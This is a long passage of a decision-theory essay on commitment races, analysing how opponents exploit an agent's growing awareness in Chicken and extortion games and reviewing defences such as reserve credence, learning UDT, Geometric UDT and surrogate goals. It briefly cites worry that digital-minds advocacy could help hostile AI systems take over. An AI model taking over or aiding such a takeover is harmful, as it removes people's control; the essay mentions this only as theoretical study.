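### What an opponent has to achieve

An updateful Alice swerves whenever she sees a predictor dare, so a predictor of any type can make her swerve just by daring where she can see it.

The daring affects an open-minded Alice only through the hypotheses it brings to mind, and she doesn't treat it as evidence. She swerves only if her revised prior for crazy predictors, p(C), is above the threshold of 1/10, so she dares if she settles on 0.05.

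The last two columns of the table give each agent's average payoff for two possible shares of crazy predictors, whatever the agent believes the share to be.

| Agent | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 30% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded, committed before the discovery | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −3 |
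| EA-OMU, revised prior of 0.05 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −3 |
| EA-OMU, revised prior of 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Over a hundred encounters, five of them with crazy predictors, an updateful agent loses 100, while an open-minded agent with an accurate prior loses 50, all in five crashes.

Awareness is therefore a less reliable way to deliver a threat than evidence. Kokotajlo himself suggested one reason, which is that Alice's reconstructed prior doesn't change when an opponent does something it already covers. He thought this plausible but wanted to see how much of the problem it solved. It solves quite a lot in Chicken. Once Alice has considered crazy predictors and given them a probability of 0.05, she will dare no matter how many predictors dare at her.

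The opponent could still mention further hypotheses, and whether this works depends on how Alice groups them. Suppose he tells her about a driver whose steering has failed, then one who has been paid to crash, and then a fanatic who never yields. Each time, she gives the new hypothesis 0.04 and scales everything else down. Her total credence in predictors who dare regardless is 0.04 after the first remark, about 0.08 after the second and about 0.12 after the third, at which point she swerves. She could avoid this by treating the three drivers as varieties of one possibility, "the predictor dares whatever I do", and dividing the original 0.04 among them.

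Whether being made aware defeats the defence also depends on how much the extortionist demands. Suppose the shopkeeper who faces damage worth 100 has just realised that some extortionists do the damage whenever a victim refuses, even if they foresaw the refusal. If he gives this kind a prior of 0.05, always refusing costs him 5 on average. Assuming that both kinds of extortionist might demand the same amount, he will pay a demand below 5 but refuse the original demand for 30. In this example, awareness growth lets an extortionist take at most 5 from him, compared with up to 100 from an updateful shopkeeper.

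That is reassuring only when the threatened harm is moderate. In Schwarz's case, the blackmailer wants $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a credence of just over one in a million in blackmailers who can't be deterred makes paying the better policy. Alice would give almost any hypothesis she takes seriously more credence than that.

### Whom Alice has lost to

When Alice swerves after a discovery, she could compare herself with at least three agents. One is her unaware self, who always dares. Another is her fully aware self, an updateless agent who had the revised prior from the start. A third is an updateful agent. The table shows how much better or worse Alice does than each of them if her revised prior is 0.3.

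| Compared with | If the predictor is normal | If the predictor is crazy | On average, by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her unaware self | −1 | +9 | +2 |
| Her fully aware self | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An updateful agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, Alice does worse than her unaware self only when the predictor is normal, and then by 1. This is the loss that meets the definition of awareness-growth exploitability. Her unaware self resists normal predictors well, but only because she doesn't know that she will crash into the crazy ones. Once Alice does know, her unaware self's performance against normal predictors seems a poor standard for her.

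Clifton's reply relies on comparing Alice with her fully aware self, and by that comparison she loses nothing. Kokotajlo asked what the theory "buys us", and the last row gives his scepticism some support. With a prior of 0.3, Alice swerves just as an updateful agent would, so being updateless gains her nothing against this opponent. If her revised prior is 0.05, she dares. She then does 1 better than an updateful agent against a normal predictor and 9 worse against a crazy one, which puts her 0.5 ahead on average.

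The comparisons also show that a single surprise can have lasting effects. Suppose Alice's revised prior is 0.3 and she later meets another normal predictor. It foresees that she will swerve, so it dares and she loses 1 again. This predictor hasn't exploited her awareness growth in the technical sense, because she learned about crazy predictors earlier. But compared with her unaware self, she loses 1 to every normal predictor she meets from then on, so an opponent who surprises her once also benefits those she meets later.

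### When crazy commitments pay

Kokotajlo's gloating threatener targets Alice because he knows that she follows EA-OMU. If he had foreseen that she would refuse, he wouldn't have made the threat. He is therefore in effect a normal predictor, and Alice has no reason to raise p(C) because of opponents like him. She should count only those who would threaten even someone who refuses.

The race therefore returns only if some opponents commit without first looking at Alice's policy. Whether they gain by this depends on how most agents behave. Suppose that one predictor in five is blind, meaning it can't foresee what an individual agent will do, that the rest are normal, and that a predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's. A blind predictor gets −1 if it swerves. If it dares, it gets 0 against an agent who gives way and −10 against one who refuses. Daring therefore has the higher expected payoff if more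 than nine agents in ten give way.

Suppose all agents give way. The blind predictors then dare, so p(C) is 0.2. Given that prior, giving way is the right policy, and every agent gets −1. Now suppose all agents refuse. The blind predictors then swerve and nobody dares regardless, so refusing is the right policy and every agent gets 0. Both patterns sustain themselves, and EA-OMU allows either, because an agent who follows it does what is best by her prior, and her prior would be accurate in both.

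A spectacular crazy act could move agents from the better pattern to the worse one. If nearly all of them responded by raising p(C) above 1/10, they would start giving way, blind predictors would start to gain by daring, and the new prior would become accurate. This supports Kokotajlo's worry more strongly than his own example does, because no agent makes a mistake after the first overreaction.

An agent who knew that the others decided by the same procedure could conclude that she should refuse, because if she refused, they would too, and the blind predictors would then learn to swerve. But she would have to be aware of the connection between her decision and theirs, and confident enough in it to risk a crash.

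### Dagon's objection from a fixed prior

Dagon, the commenter who thinks that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first, has a different objection to open-mindedness, which is that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual form of the game. Suppose Alice puts the odds at more than a thousand to one that she is moving first against a rational opponent. She should commit to daring. But if she can revoke the commitment and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will want to swerve, and she will end up worse off than if her opponent had known that she couldn't change course.

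Dagon argues that revocation is worthwhile only if some opponents are irrational, which would be a huge change to the problem. If Alice thinks some of them might be, her probabilities should already reflect this. She may become more cautious because she suspects that her model is imperfect, but she is then only replacing one specific probability distribution with another. She should then commit or not, whichever has the higher expected value.

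Dagon supports this with conservation of expected evidence, the principle that limited what the prosecutor could achieve by choosing how to investigate. Alice can't expect to discover that crazy predictors are more common than she now thinks, so she has no reason to keep a commitment open for the sake of that discovery.

The three authors agreed that Alice can and should include a catch-all hypothesis that the specific possibilities she has thought of are all wrong. She might then not commit to daring in the first place, depending on how she values each policy if the catch-all is true. But a catch-all doesn't tell her what to do once she becomes aware of crazy predictors. She still has to judge her commitment either by the prior of her less aware self or by the prior she should have had. As for conservation of expected evidence, Alice doesn't expect to find crazy predictors more likely, because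 she has no conception of them at the outset. She may expect her awareness to grow without expecting her assessment of any policy to go up or down.

This answers the argument from conservation, which constrains only credences an agent already has. Dagon's advice to rely on current probability estimates is also closer to EA-OMU than it looks, since an EA-OMU agent uses her current estimate of how common each type was at the outset. The two differ on whether a commitment she made using a worse estimate should still bind her.

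Dagon's last objection is harder to dismiss. Dagon thinks what matters is the actual distribution of opponents and the loss from failing to commit against normal ones. If Alice's revised prior that a predictor is crazy is 0.3, but only one in a thousand is, she gets −1 by swerving when she could have averaged −0.01 by always daring. If 30 per cent really are crazy, sticking to her old commitment leaves her 2 worse off on average. Alice can't know the true share, so no rule for revising commitments protects her from both errors. This possibility of error matters for Clifton's reply, because Alice is only as well off as her fully aware self if she ends up with the prior that her fully aware self would have had.

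### An opponent who reveals only part of the list

Her prior can go wrong even if she gives sensible weight to every hypothesis she has heard of, because an opponent may have told her about some hypotheses and not others. An invented extension of the Chicken example shows how he could benefit from this.

Suppose there is a third type of predictor, a bluffer. It dares regardless of Alice's policy, but backs down at the last moment if she dares too. Alice gets 0 if she dares against a bluffer and −1 if she swerves. When she is aware only of normal and crazy predictors, she assigns them probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. When she also becomes aware of bluffers, she assigns them a probability of 0.5 and keeps the ratio between the other two the same.

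| Types Alice is aware of | Prior for normal | Prior for crazy | Prior for bluffer | Always dare | Swerve when the predictor dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | none | none | 0 | −1 |
| Normal and crazy | 0.85 | 0.15 | none | −1.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

Alice should dare if she knows only about normal predictors, swerve if she also knows about crazy ones, and dare if she knows about all three types. A normal predictor can therefore gain by telling her about the crazy type but not the third, because it can then dare and expect her to swerve. If she had known about all three, it would have had to swerve itself.

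Alice's reaction to the partial list lowers her average payoff by 0.25 under the prior that covers all three types. She gets 1 less against normal predictors and bluffers, and 9 more against crazy ones. If she had been completely unaware, she would have chosen the better policy, though for the wrong reasons.

Clifton's claim about incentives is ambiguous in a case like this. Alice would have wanted to learn about crazy predictors as part of the complete list, but not to learn about them alone and then have to act. Normal predictors and bluffers both have an incentive to put her in that second position, since both gain if she swerves. None of her opponents has a reason to tell her about bluffers.

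A defender can rightly reply that an agent can only act on what she is aware of, and that Alice will revise her policy again if bluffers ever occur to her. But in Chicken she has to decide at once, so the opponent only needs to keep her unaware of bluffers until she has decided.

The example works only if the missing hypothesis is probable enough. If the ratio between normal and crazy predictors stays the same, Alice should change her mind only when she gives bluffers a probability above 1/3. If she gave them 0.2, p(C) would still be 0.12, and the partial list would have led her to the right policy. The larger her revised prior for crazy predictors, the more probability bluffers need. If she had started from 0.3, they would need more than 2/3.

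People can select evidence in the same self-serving way, but a listener who knows what they might be hiding can take their silence into account. In Li and Schipper's model, buyers who had never conceived of a product's feature couldn't do this, because they didn't know there was anything to disclose. Alice has never conceived of bluffers, so she can't do it either. She may suspect that the predictor has left something out, but that alone doesn't tell her whether to swerve or dare.

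### Proofs and arguments

An opponent can also influence Alice by giving her an argument. Kokotajlo called reconstructing a prior "fishy" partly for this reason. An agent has to remove everything she has learned from experience while keeping what she has worked out by reasoning, and he doubted that these are really distinct. Even if they are, he thought the theory might deal only with the part of the race that involves empirical evidence.

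The reply defending the paper uses a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical proposition, P. The agent becomes aware of P and learns a proof of it at the same moment. Under open-minded updatelessness, she should set the proof aside, work out what credence she would have given P if she had thought of it at the outset, and do what she would have committed to with that credence.

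Suppose, with Nesov's amounts, that Omega asks for $100 because P is true and would have paid $10,000 if P had been false. If her original credence in P should have been q, the policy of paying is worth

$10,000 × (1 − q) − $100 × q,

so she should pay as long as q is below about 0.99. If P says that some remote digit of pi is even, 1/2 is a natural value for q. If P has a proof that takes three lines, it is much less clear. An agent who had thought about P for a minute at the outset would have been certain of it, and then she should refuse. The answer depends on how much reasoning she is supposed to have done by time 0.

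The reply granted that nobody knows how to assign logical priors, which are credences in propositions that reasoning alone could settle, but said that this is a difficulty for every decision theory that uses them. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work and suggest a framework that Pettigrew published in 2020 as one place to start. They also say they haven't addressed how to find better principles for setting priors, and that it isn't clear such principles exist.

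Others share the difficulty, but an opponent could use it against an open-minded agent in particular. Suppose Alice already knows about crazy predictors and gives them a probability of 0.05. A normal predictor shows her a calculation implying that 30 per cent of predictors dare whatever she does. The calculation uses only facts about evolution that she accepted from the start. If she counts the result as something she has learned, she sets it aside, keeps her prior at 0.05 and dares. If she thinks it shows what her prior should have been all along, she adopts 0.3 and swerves, so the threat succeeds.

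Many arguments both introduce new concepts and change an agent's credence in propositions she had already conceived of, so asking whether she had already conceived of a proposition doesn't always separate awareness growth from other learning. By that test, the calculation isn't awareness growth, because Alice already had a credence in "the predictor is crazy". But the calculation might rely on a concept from evolutionary theory that was new to her, and without that concept she might have been unable to reach or even understand the conclusion.

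De Canson offers a stricter way to separate the two, since she understands awareness growth as an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. On that view, acquiring the concept lets Alice make finer distinctions, and if her total credence in crazy predictors then rises from 0.05 to 0.3, something other than the new distinctions must explain the rise. This identifies the step that an opponent would want to disguise, but it doesn't settle whether Alice should accept the higher figure. Her 0.05 may have been inconsistent with her other beliefs. In that case the calculation corrects a mistake in her prior, and it seems perverse to keep the mistake just to stay updateless.

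### The race to stop thinking

Kokotajlo also worries that the race will recur in the order in which agents reason. He wrote his original post after a conversation with Abram Demski convinced him that going updateless wouldn't solve the problem. Agents aren't logically omniscient, meaning they don't know everything that follows from what they know. They build up their hypotheses and make their priors coherent over time, and one agent can get further than another before committing.

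An agent can become aware of a threat without its opponent doing anything. A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a case in which Alice never drives straight once she has worked out that Bob's decision theory always makes him drive straight. Bob's best response is to adopt such a theory and make this as obvious as possible to anyone who studies him. Alice then becomes aware of the threat just by thinking about Bob.

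Alice might therefore prefer to stop thinking before she gets that far. Suppose she and Bob each decide whether to commit to daring now or to think for longer. If both think for longer, they find a way to split the loss, and each gets −0.5. If only one commits, the other finds out and gives way, so the one who committed gets 0 and the other gets −1. If both commit, they crash and each gets −10. These payoffs make the decision about how long to think another game of Chicken. If Alice's credence that Bob will commit early is c, her expected payoff is −10c from committing and −c − 0.5(1 − c) from thinking for longer. She does better to commit if c is below 1/19, or about 0.05.

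Clifton sees this as the problem that open-mindedness is meant to ease. He wrote that agents commit on the basis of "dumb" priors because they think it would be dangerous to make those priors less dumb. Under EA-OMU, the right standard is the prior they would have if they were fully aware, and by that standard agents such as Alice have nothing to fear from further thought. But when Alice decides whether to keep thinking, she has only her present prior, and by that prior someone who thinks for longer sometimes gives way to someone who didn't.

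In a later comment, Clifton distinguished two situations in which an agent might wonder whether to remain open-minded. In the first, she knows of specific reasons why it would be harmful, for example that other agents would punish her for it. If these reasons are strong enough, EA-OMU can itself recommend that she abandon it. In the second, she knows of no such reason, so it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded does more harm than good. The distinction is sensible, but an agent who has heard of commitment races already knows a specific reason to close her mind. If she thinks it is strong enough, EA-OMU permits her to do so early, as Kokotajlo feared she would.

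An agent could try to escape threats by refusing to model the other party until she has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this idea (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person). In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and gave up the claim that resisting this sort of influence is easy, but kept a more modest proposal for preventing two slightly overlapping commitments from ending in disaster. Alice can avoid learning of Bob's threats by committing before she thinks about him, but if Bob does the same, neither finds out that their commitments are incompatible until they meet.

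## Proposed ways to limit exploitation through awareness

Alice might do better if she prepared for surprises before she met an opponent who could cause one. Several people have proposed ways to do this, mostly for other problems. A simple test of each proposal is whether Alice swerves or dares in Chicken when a predictor dares and she thinks of crazy predictors for the first time.

### Leaving room for the unknown

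The agents in Karni and Vierø's first model of reverse Bayesianism never expect to discover anything. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) drops this assumption by adding a consequence called "none of the above". For the conservationist with two acts, each act can now lead to "cleared", "thriving" or "none of the above", so there are nine states. She can fully describe four of them. Her credence in the other five measures how strongly she expects to be surprised.

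When an agent discovers a new consequence, she keeps the ratios between her credences in the old states she could fully describe. She does the same for the states she could only partly describe, each of which now splits into several. The balance of credence between the two groups can change. Karni and Vierø say that she has a decreasing sense of ignorance if she now thinks further surprises are less likely, and an increasing one if she thinks they are more likely. Exploration of the Earth illustrates the decreasing case, since each new region found left fewer to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA illustrates the increasing case, since it opened up questions nobody had thought to ask.

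This difference matters a lot to Alice. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.92 in normal predictors and 0.08 in some kind she hasn't thought of. Here are three ways she could make room for crazy predictors, all of which the model permits.

| Sense of ignorance | Normal | Crazy | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.92 | none | 0.08 |
| Decreasing | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
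| Constant | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Increasing | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If her sense of ignorance is constant, all the credence she gives to crazy predictors comes from normal ones, just as if she had held nothing in reserve. She could instead resolve in advance to take the credence for any new kind of predictor entirely from her reserve. However many kinds an opponent then mentioned, their total credence would not exceed 0.08. Even if all of them dared whatever she did, always daring would be worth −0.8, which is better than the −1 from swerving, so she would dare.

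Her safety then depends on the number 0.08. If 30 per cent of predictors are in fact crazy, she loses 3 on average by daring, and the cap stops her from correcting this until she has evidence about how common crazy predictors are.

She also has to decide how good or bad the unknown would be. Karni and Vierø let an agent assign a utility to "none of the above", low if the unknown frightens her and high if it excites her. In their example, a captain chooses between sailing to India around the Cape of Good Hope and trying a new route to the west. She is sure that the familiar route ends either in India or in a shipwreck, but the western route might lead to something she can't imagine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the familiar route reaches India with probability 0.8, while the western route reaches India with probability 0.5, ends in a shipwreck with probability 0.2 and leads to the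 unknown with probability 0.3. If India is worth 1 and a shipwreck 0, she should sail west only if she thinks the unknown would be worth more than India.

A fearful Alice can lose to normal predictors before anyone surprises her. Suppose her reserve is 0.15 and she assumes that every unknown predictor would crash into her. Always daring is then worth −1.5, so she plans to swerve from the start. Normal predictors can therefore dare without making her aware of anything new. If she instead assumes that half of the unknown predictors would back down, always daring is worth −0.75 and she dares.

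DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that such numbers are arbitrary. He considers people who want to do the most good over the whole future. Suppose they favour campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, then realise that the campaign might help hostile AI systems take over by winning them sympathy. This may be a reason to expect more bad news among the possibilities they haven't thought of. To judge how strong a reason it is, they would need to estimate how likely they were to think of this danger under each view of what the remaining possibilities are like. DiGiovanni sees little basis for such estimates. People discover hypotheses through their interests and chance conversations, so the ones they know about may be a very unrepresentative sample.

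He therefore uses a set of probability distributions, and considers one strategy better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. By this standard, Alice can't rank her two policies if her reserve is 0.15, though she still has to choose one. Always daring is worth anything from −1.5 to 0, depending on what the unknown predictors are like, and swerving is worth −1.

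DiGiovanni doesn't think this problem paralyses people in ordinary, local decisions, where their estimates are usually precise enough. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to him, notes that it is hard to say where someone's understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. A shopkeeper in a town with a long history of extortion could look at how past surprises turned out, roughly as Grant and Quiggin recommend, but this would be much harder against an opponent unlike any before it.

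Alice has one advantage over the altruists, because she knows which way her sample is biased and they don't. All the predictors do better if she swerves, so what they tell her will overrepresent reasons for swerving. She can infer that the possibilities she hasn't heard about probably include more reasons for daring, although she can't infer how many.

### Letting the prior learn

Even with a reserve, Alice still has a prior that she fixed before she knew much. In *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski argues that an updateless agent should let its prior change as it learns. He begins with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks you for $100 because a coin landed tails, and you pay. A week later it asks again because of the same toss, and it plans to return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for each week in which it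 predicted you would pay after tails.

The hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first under the original prior, so an agent following UDT never stops paying. Demski expects many readers to start feeling foolish well before the hundredth payment, because all this money benefits a world that didn't happen. For readers who still don't feel foolish, he suggests replacing the coin with a digit of pi.

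The usual analysis of counterfactual mugging also assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. Demski imagines an agent who initially gave equal credence to living on Earth and in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with an updateful policy. Under UDT, the agent still counts the lizards' reward even though it can see that it is on Earth. It therefore refuses to pay Omega if the reward exceeds what paying is worth on Earth, which is $4,950 with Nesov's amounts and a single mugging. Even if the agent's prior for Lizard World was only one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million would be enough.

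Lizard World is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent surprises by starting with a very broad prior. An agent needs many hypotheses to learn which world it is in, but a long list will probably include some strange worlds with enormous rewards. Under UDT, the agent keeps trying to earn rewards in those worlds even after learning that it isn't in any of them.

Demski offers two conditions that would prevent this. Let P_n be the agent's prior after conditioning on its first n observations.

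- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility by P_n.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

An agent could satisfy Eventual Learning by using a prior that is always a year out of date. It would pay Omega a total of about $5,200 over about a year and then stop. If each mugging used a new coin, it would keep paying, because its prior wouldn't yet include the result of the latest toss. Learning-UDT can instead restrict the prior without changing the decision rule, so that worlds the agent has ruled out eventually stop affecting its choices. Demski doesn't know whether any suitably rich prior meets this condition. He doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

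Neither condition covers hypotheses that are new to the agent, but Alice could extend the idea by waiting before she lets a new hypothesis affect her policy. While she waits, she dares even when the predictor dares. Normal predictors foresee this and swerve, so any predictor that dares must be crazy. By the end of the delay, she can replace her guess about p(C) with the observed frequency of crazy predictors. She couldn't have measured this frequency if she had started swerving, because normal predictors would then have dared too.

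The delay can cause large losses. If 30 per cent of predictors are crazy and she meets 20 of them before it ends, she should expect six crashes and a loss of 60, compared with a loss of 20 if she had swerved every time. A patient opponent could also crash on purpose to raise her count. If its payoffs mirror hers, it loses 9 more by crashing than by swerving, and it gains 1 each time she later swerves when she would otherwise have dared. If one extra crash is enough to change her policy, the opponent gains overall when it expects more than nine such meetings.

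### Whether a learning agent would rewrite itself

Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection, that an agent expecting to update will want to modify itself so that it doesn't. For example, before the coin toss, each of the first two years of paying Omega is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 by the prior, so an agent that knows it will stop after one year would gladly bind itself to continue paying.

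Demski answers that the agent would want this only if it trusted its prior. A prior broad enough to learn from contains a lot of nonsense, and an agent that realises this has a reason not to commit to it forever. The critic replies that an agent must trust its prior, since this is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski points out that people can reasonably expect their later beliefs to be more accurate than their present ones without knowing what those beliefs will be. The critic says that a good prior already allows for this, because the agent can plan how to respond to each set of beliefs it might come to hold.

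That plan requires the prior to represent all those later beliefs, and Demski doubts that there is always enough computing power for this. His doubt applies even more clearly to Alice, because her original prior couldn't represent any belief about crazy predictors, however much computing power she had.

In 2024 Demski could also say that nobody had proved UDT stable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some proofs in *Understanding Trust*. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Their simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, which selects a whole policy at once. They assume that decision problems are fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the problem is fair, both have the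 same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. They also prove a theorem, under five assumptions, about UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and doesn't know exactly what it will do later. One assumption is that each self-modification changes only a single response. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its best later action as accurately as if it already knew that action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

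These theorems partly support the critic, since an agent following UDT has no reason to abandon it in the cases they cover. But they take the agent's possible observations and prior as given. They don't show that Alice should keep her old policy after thinking of crazy predictors, because the policy now looks bad under a prior she didn't have when she chose it. They also don't show that a learning agent would always rewrite itself.

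Demski and colleagues also want the theory to work even with a "terrible" prior, such as that of an agent that has hardly begun to think. Their example is a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If you're willing to pay, you lose $10 on heads and may gain $100 on tails. If Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and treat the coin as fair. Similarly, Alice can use whatever statistics she has about predictors, as long as the predictors assume she has them. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to what an agent learns by thinking.

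### Bargaining between hypotheses

*In defense of open minded UDT* also suggests having the agent's hypotheses bargain with one another, an idea Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask you for money five times, each time based on the same coin flip. UDT pays every time. Under Demski's bargaining proposal, you would instead maximize the product of the amounts you would end up with after heads and after tails.

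| Times you would pay | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You therefore pay twice, assuming both sides would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would keep its $500, the tails side could only lose by paying and would refuse.

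Demski developed the idea into a proposal in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025). In his main example, people build a superintelligent machine without knowing whether human values favour puppies or rainbows, and give each a probability of one half. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing. The machine soon learns which hypothesis is true, but it chooses its policy using the prior probabilities.

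Under some hypotheses about values, which Demski calls "nosy neighbours", what would have happened in the other possible world also matters. The expected utilities change if people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where people turned out to value rainbows, and people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where people turned out to value puppies.

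| Policy | Caring only about one's own world | Caring equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, a machine following UDT always makes rainbows. If people turn out to value puppies, they get nothing, even though the machine knows what they want.

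Geometric UDT uses what an updateful agent would do as its fallback. In this example, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The machine then looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the two hypotheses' gains over the fallback. Any policy that does better than the fallback under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the machine follows the fallback.

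It can do better when there are gains from trade between the hypotheses. Suppose we change the example so that rainbows are three times as easy to make in the puppy world and puppies are three times as easy to make in the rainbow world. If the machine makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, the values rise to 300 and 270. These are gains of 200 and 180, with a product of 36,000.

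A policy chosen this way also maximizes expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls "fair" to distinguish it from the "honest" prior that represents the agent's actual beliefs. The agent therefore still follows UDT, but with weights chosen so that the policy does at least as well under each hypothesis as updating would.

A commenter objected that always making rainbows seems right in the nosy example. If people care equally about both worlds whatever their values are, there is no point in finding out which world this is, so the machine should make whatever is cheaper. Demski answered that this would be correct if the even odds represented a settled preference, but not if they represent uncertainty about people's true values. He claimed that one can know Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be. That is true compared with the updateful fallback, which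 Geometric UDT never does worse than, but not compared with always making rainbows, which gives people who value rainbows 200 rather than 100. Demski later seemed to see the commenter's point.

Hypotheses that are exact opposites cause another problem. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so at best both gain zero. The product is then zero however much the other hypotheses would gain, and the agent becomes indifferent between a real improvement and the fallback. A commenter asked whether a single such pair makes the bargain fail, and Demski agreed that it does. He suggests looking for a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true one. Another commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave hypotheses worse off than the fallback.

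### Geometric UDT in Chicken

Demski doesn't apply the proposal to Chicken, but the result is easy to work out. While Alice knows only about normal predictors, she has one hypothesis. The fallback, swerving when the predictor dares, is worth −1. Always daring is worth 0, a gain of 1, so she dares.

The agent then becomes aware of crazy predictors and has two hypotheses, that the predictor is crazy and that it is not. An updateful agent swerves once either kind of predictor has dared, so the fallback is worth −1 under both hypotheses.

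| Hypothesis | Fallback | Always dare | Gain from always daring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor is normal | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The predictor is crazy | −1 | −10 | −9 |

Daring makes Alice worse off under one of the hypotheses, so there is no joint gain and she swerves, however improbable crazy predictors are. If she thinks only one predictor in a million is crazy, always daring has an expected utility of −0.00001, but she still swerves and accepts a loss of 1. Weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities, as Demski also suggests, makes no difference, because a joint gain can't leave her worse off under any hypothesis, even an improbable one. Randomizing doesn't help either, since any chance of daring leaves her worse off against a crazy predictor.

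This result is worse than under EA-OMU because a predictor only has to make Alice take the crazy-predictor hypothesis seriously enough to include it in the bargain. Under EA-OMU, it has to raise her revised prior for crazy predictors above 1/10.

The result depends on how she divides up her beliefs. If she has a single hypothesis that 5 per cent of predictors are crazy, always daring is worth −0.5, a gain of 0.5, so she dares. Suppose she distinguishes two theories about where predictors come from. If 9 per cent are crazy under the first and 2 per cent under the second, she gains 0.1 by daring under the first and 0.8 under the second, so she still dares. If 30 per cent are crazy under the first, she loses 2 by daring under that theory, so she swerves, even if she considers that theory very unlikely. An opponent would therefore try to get her to treat the most alarming version of a hypothesis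 as a separate party. The proposal has no rule for how to divide up beliefs, which seems to me its most serious weakness as a defence.

The result also assumes that Alice can't make other trades, such as buying insurance. Suppose she can buy full insurance against crashes, and insurers know that 5 per cent of predictors are crazy. At a fair price, she pays 0.5 and gets back 10 if she crashes. Buying insurance and always daring is then worth −0.5 under both hypotheses, which is better than the fallback of −1. If 30 per cent of predictors were crazy, the insurance would cost 3 and she would do better to swerve. The threshold is still 1/10, but it now applies to the insurer's estimate, which the predictor can't change by surprising Alice. This is mostly due to the insurance, since even an updateful Alice would have no reason to swerve once she had bought it.

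### Rules about who raised the hypothesis

Alice could also decide in advance how to treat hypotheses that come from someone who would gain if she believed them. Under UE-OMU, one such rule, she keeps her old plan wherever revising it would make her exploitable. A simpler rule would be to ignore, for the rest of the encounter, any possibility she learned of from an interested party.

In Chicken, this rule makes her dare, so it works well only if crazy predictors are rare. She can't limit the rule to dishonest sources, because normal and crazy predictors make the same move, which makes her aware of the same thing, and both benefit if she swerves. An opponent could also get around the rule by having a friend mention the hypothesis a week earlier. The rule is more useful if, before she has to act, she can check with someone who has no stake in her decision, such as the insurer.

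### Reducing the damage

Safe Pareto improvements make the opponent's influence less harmful without removing it. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have played. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published a post about it in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later formalized the general idea.

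The early version uses a surrogate goal, which is something an agent starts to care about so that extortionists will threaten that thing instead. Suppose the shopkeeper hires a manager who cares slightly more about a worthless vase than about the shop. An extortionist now does best by threatening the vase. The manager pays in exactly the cases where the shopkeeper would have paid, so the extortionist loses nothing. But if the manager refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the shopkeeper loses only the vase.

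*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines safe Pareto improvements more generally, for games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf. Let p be the pair of programs the players would have submitted, and let f be a way of changing each program. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for both players for every p, and at least one player does strictly better for some p. One way to achieve this is renegotiation, in which the programs replace a bad outcome with one that is better for both players. For example, two sides could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

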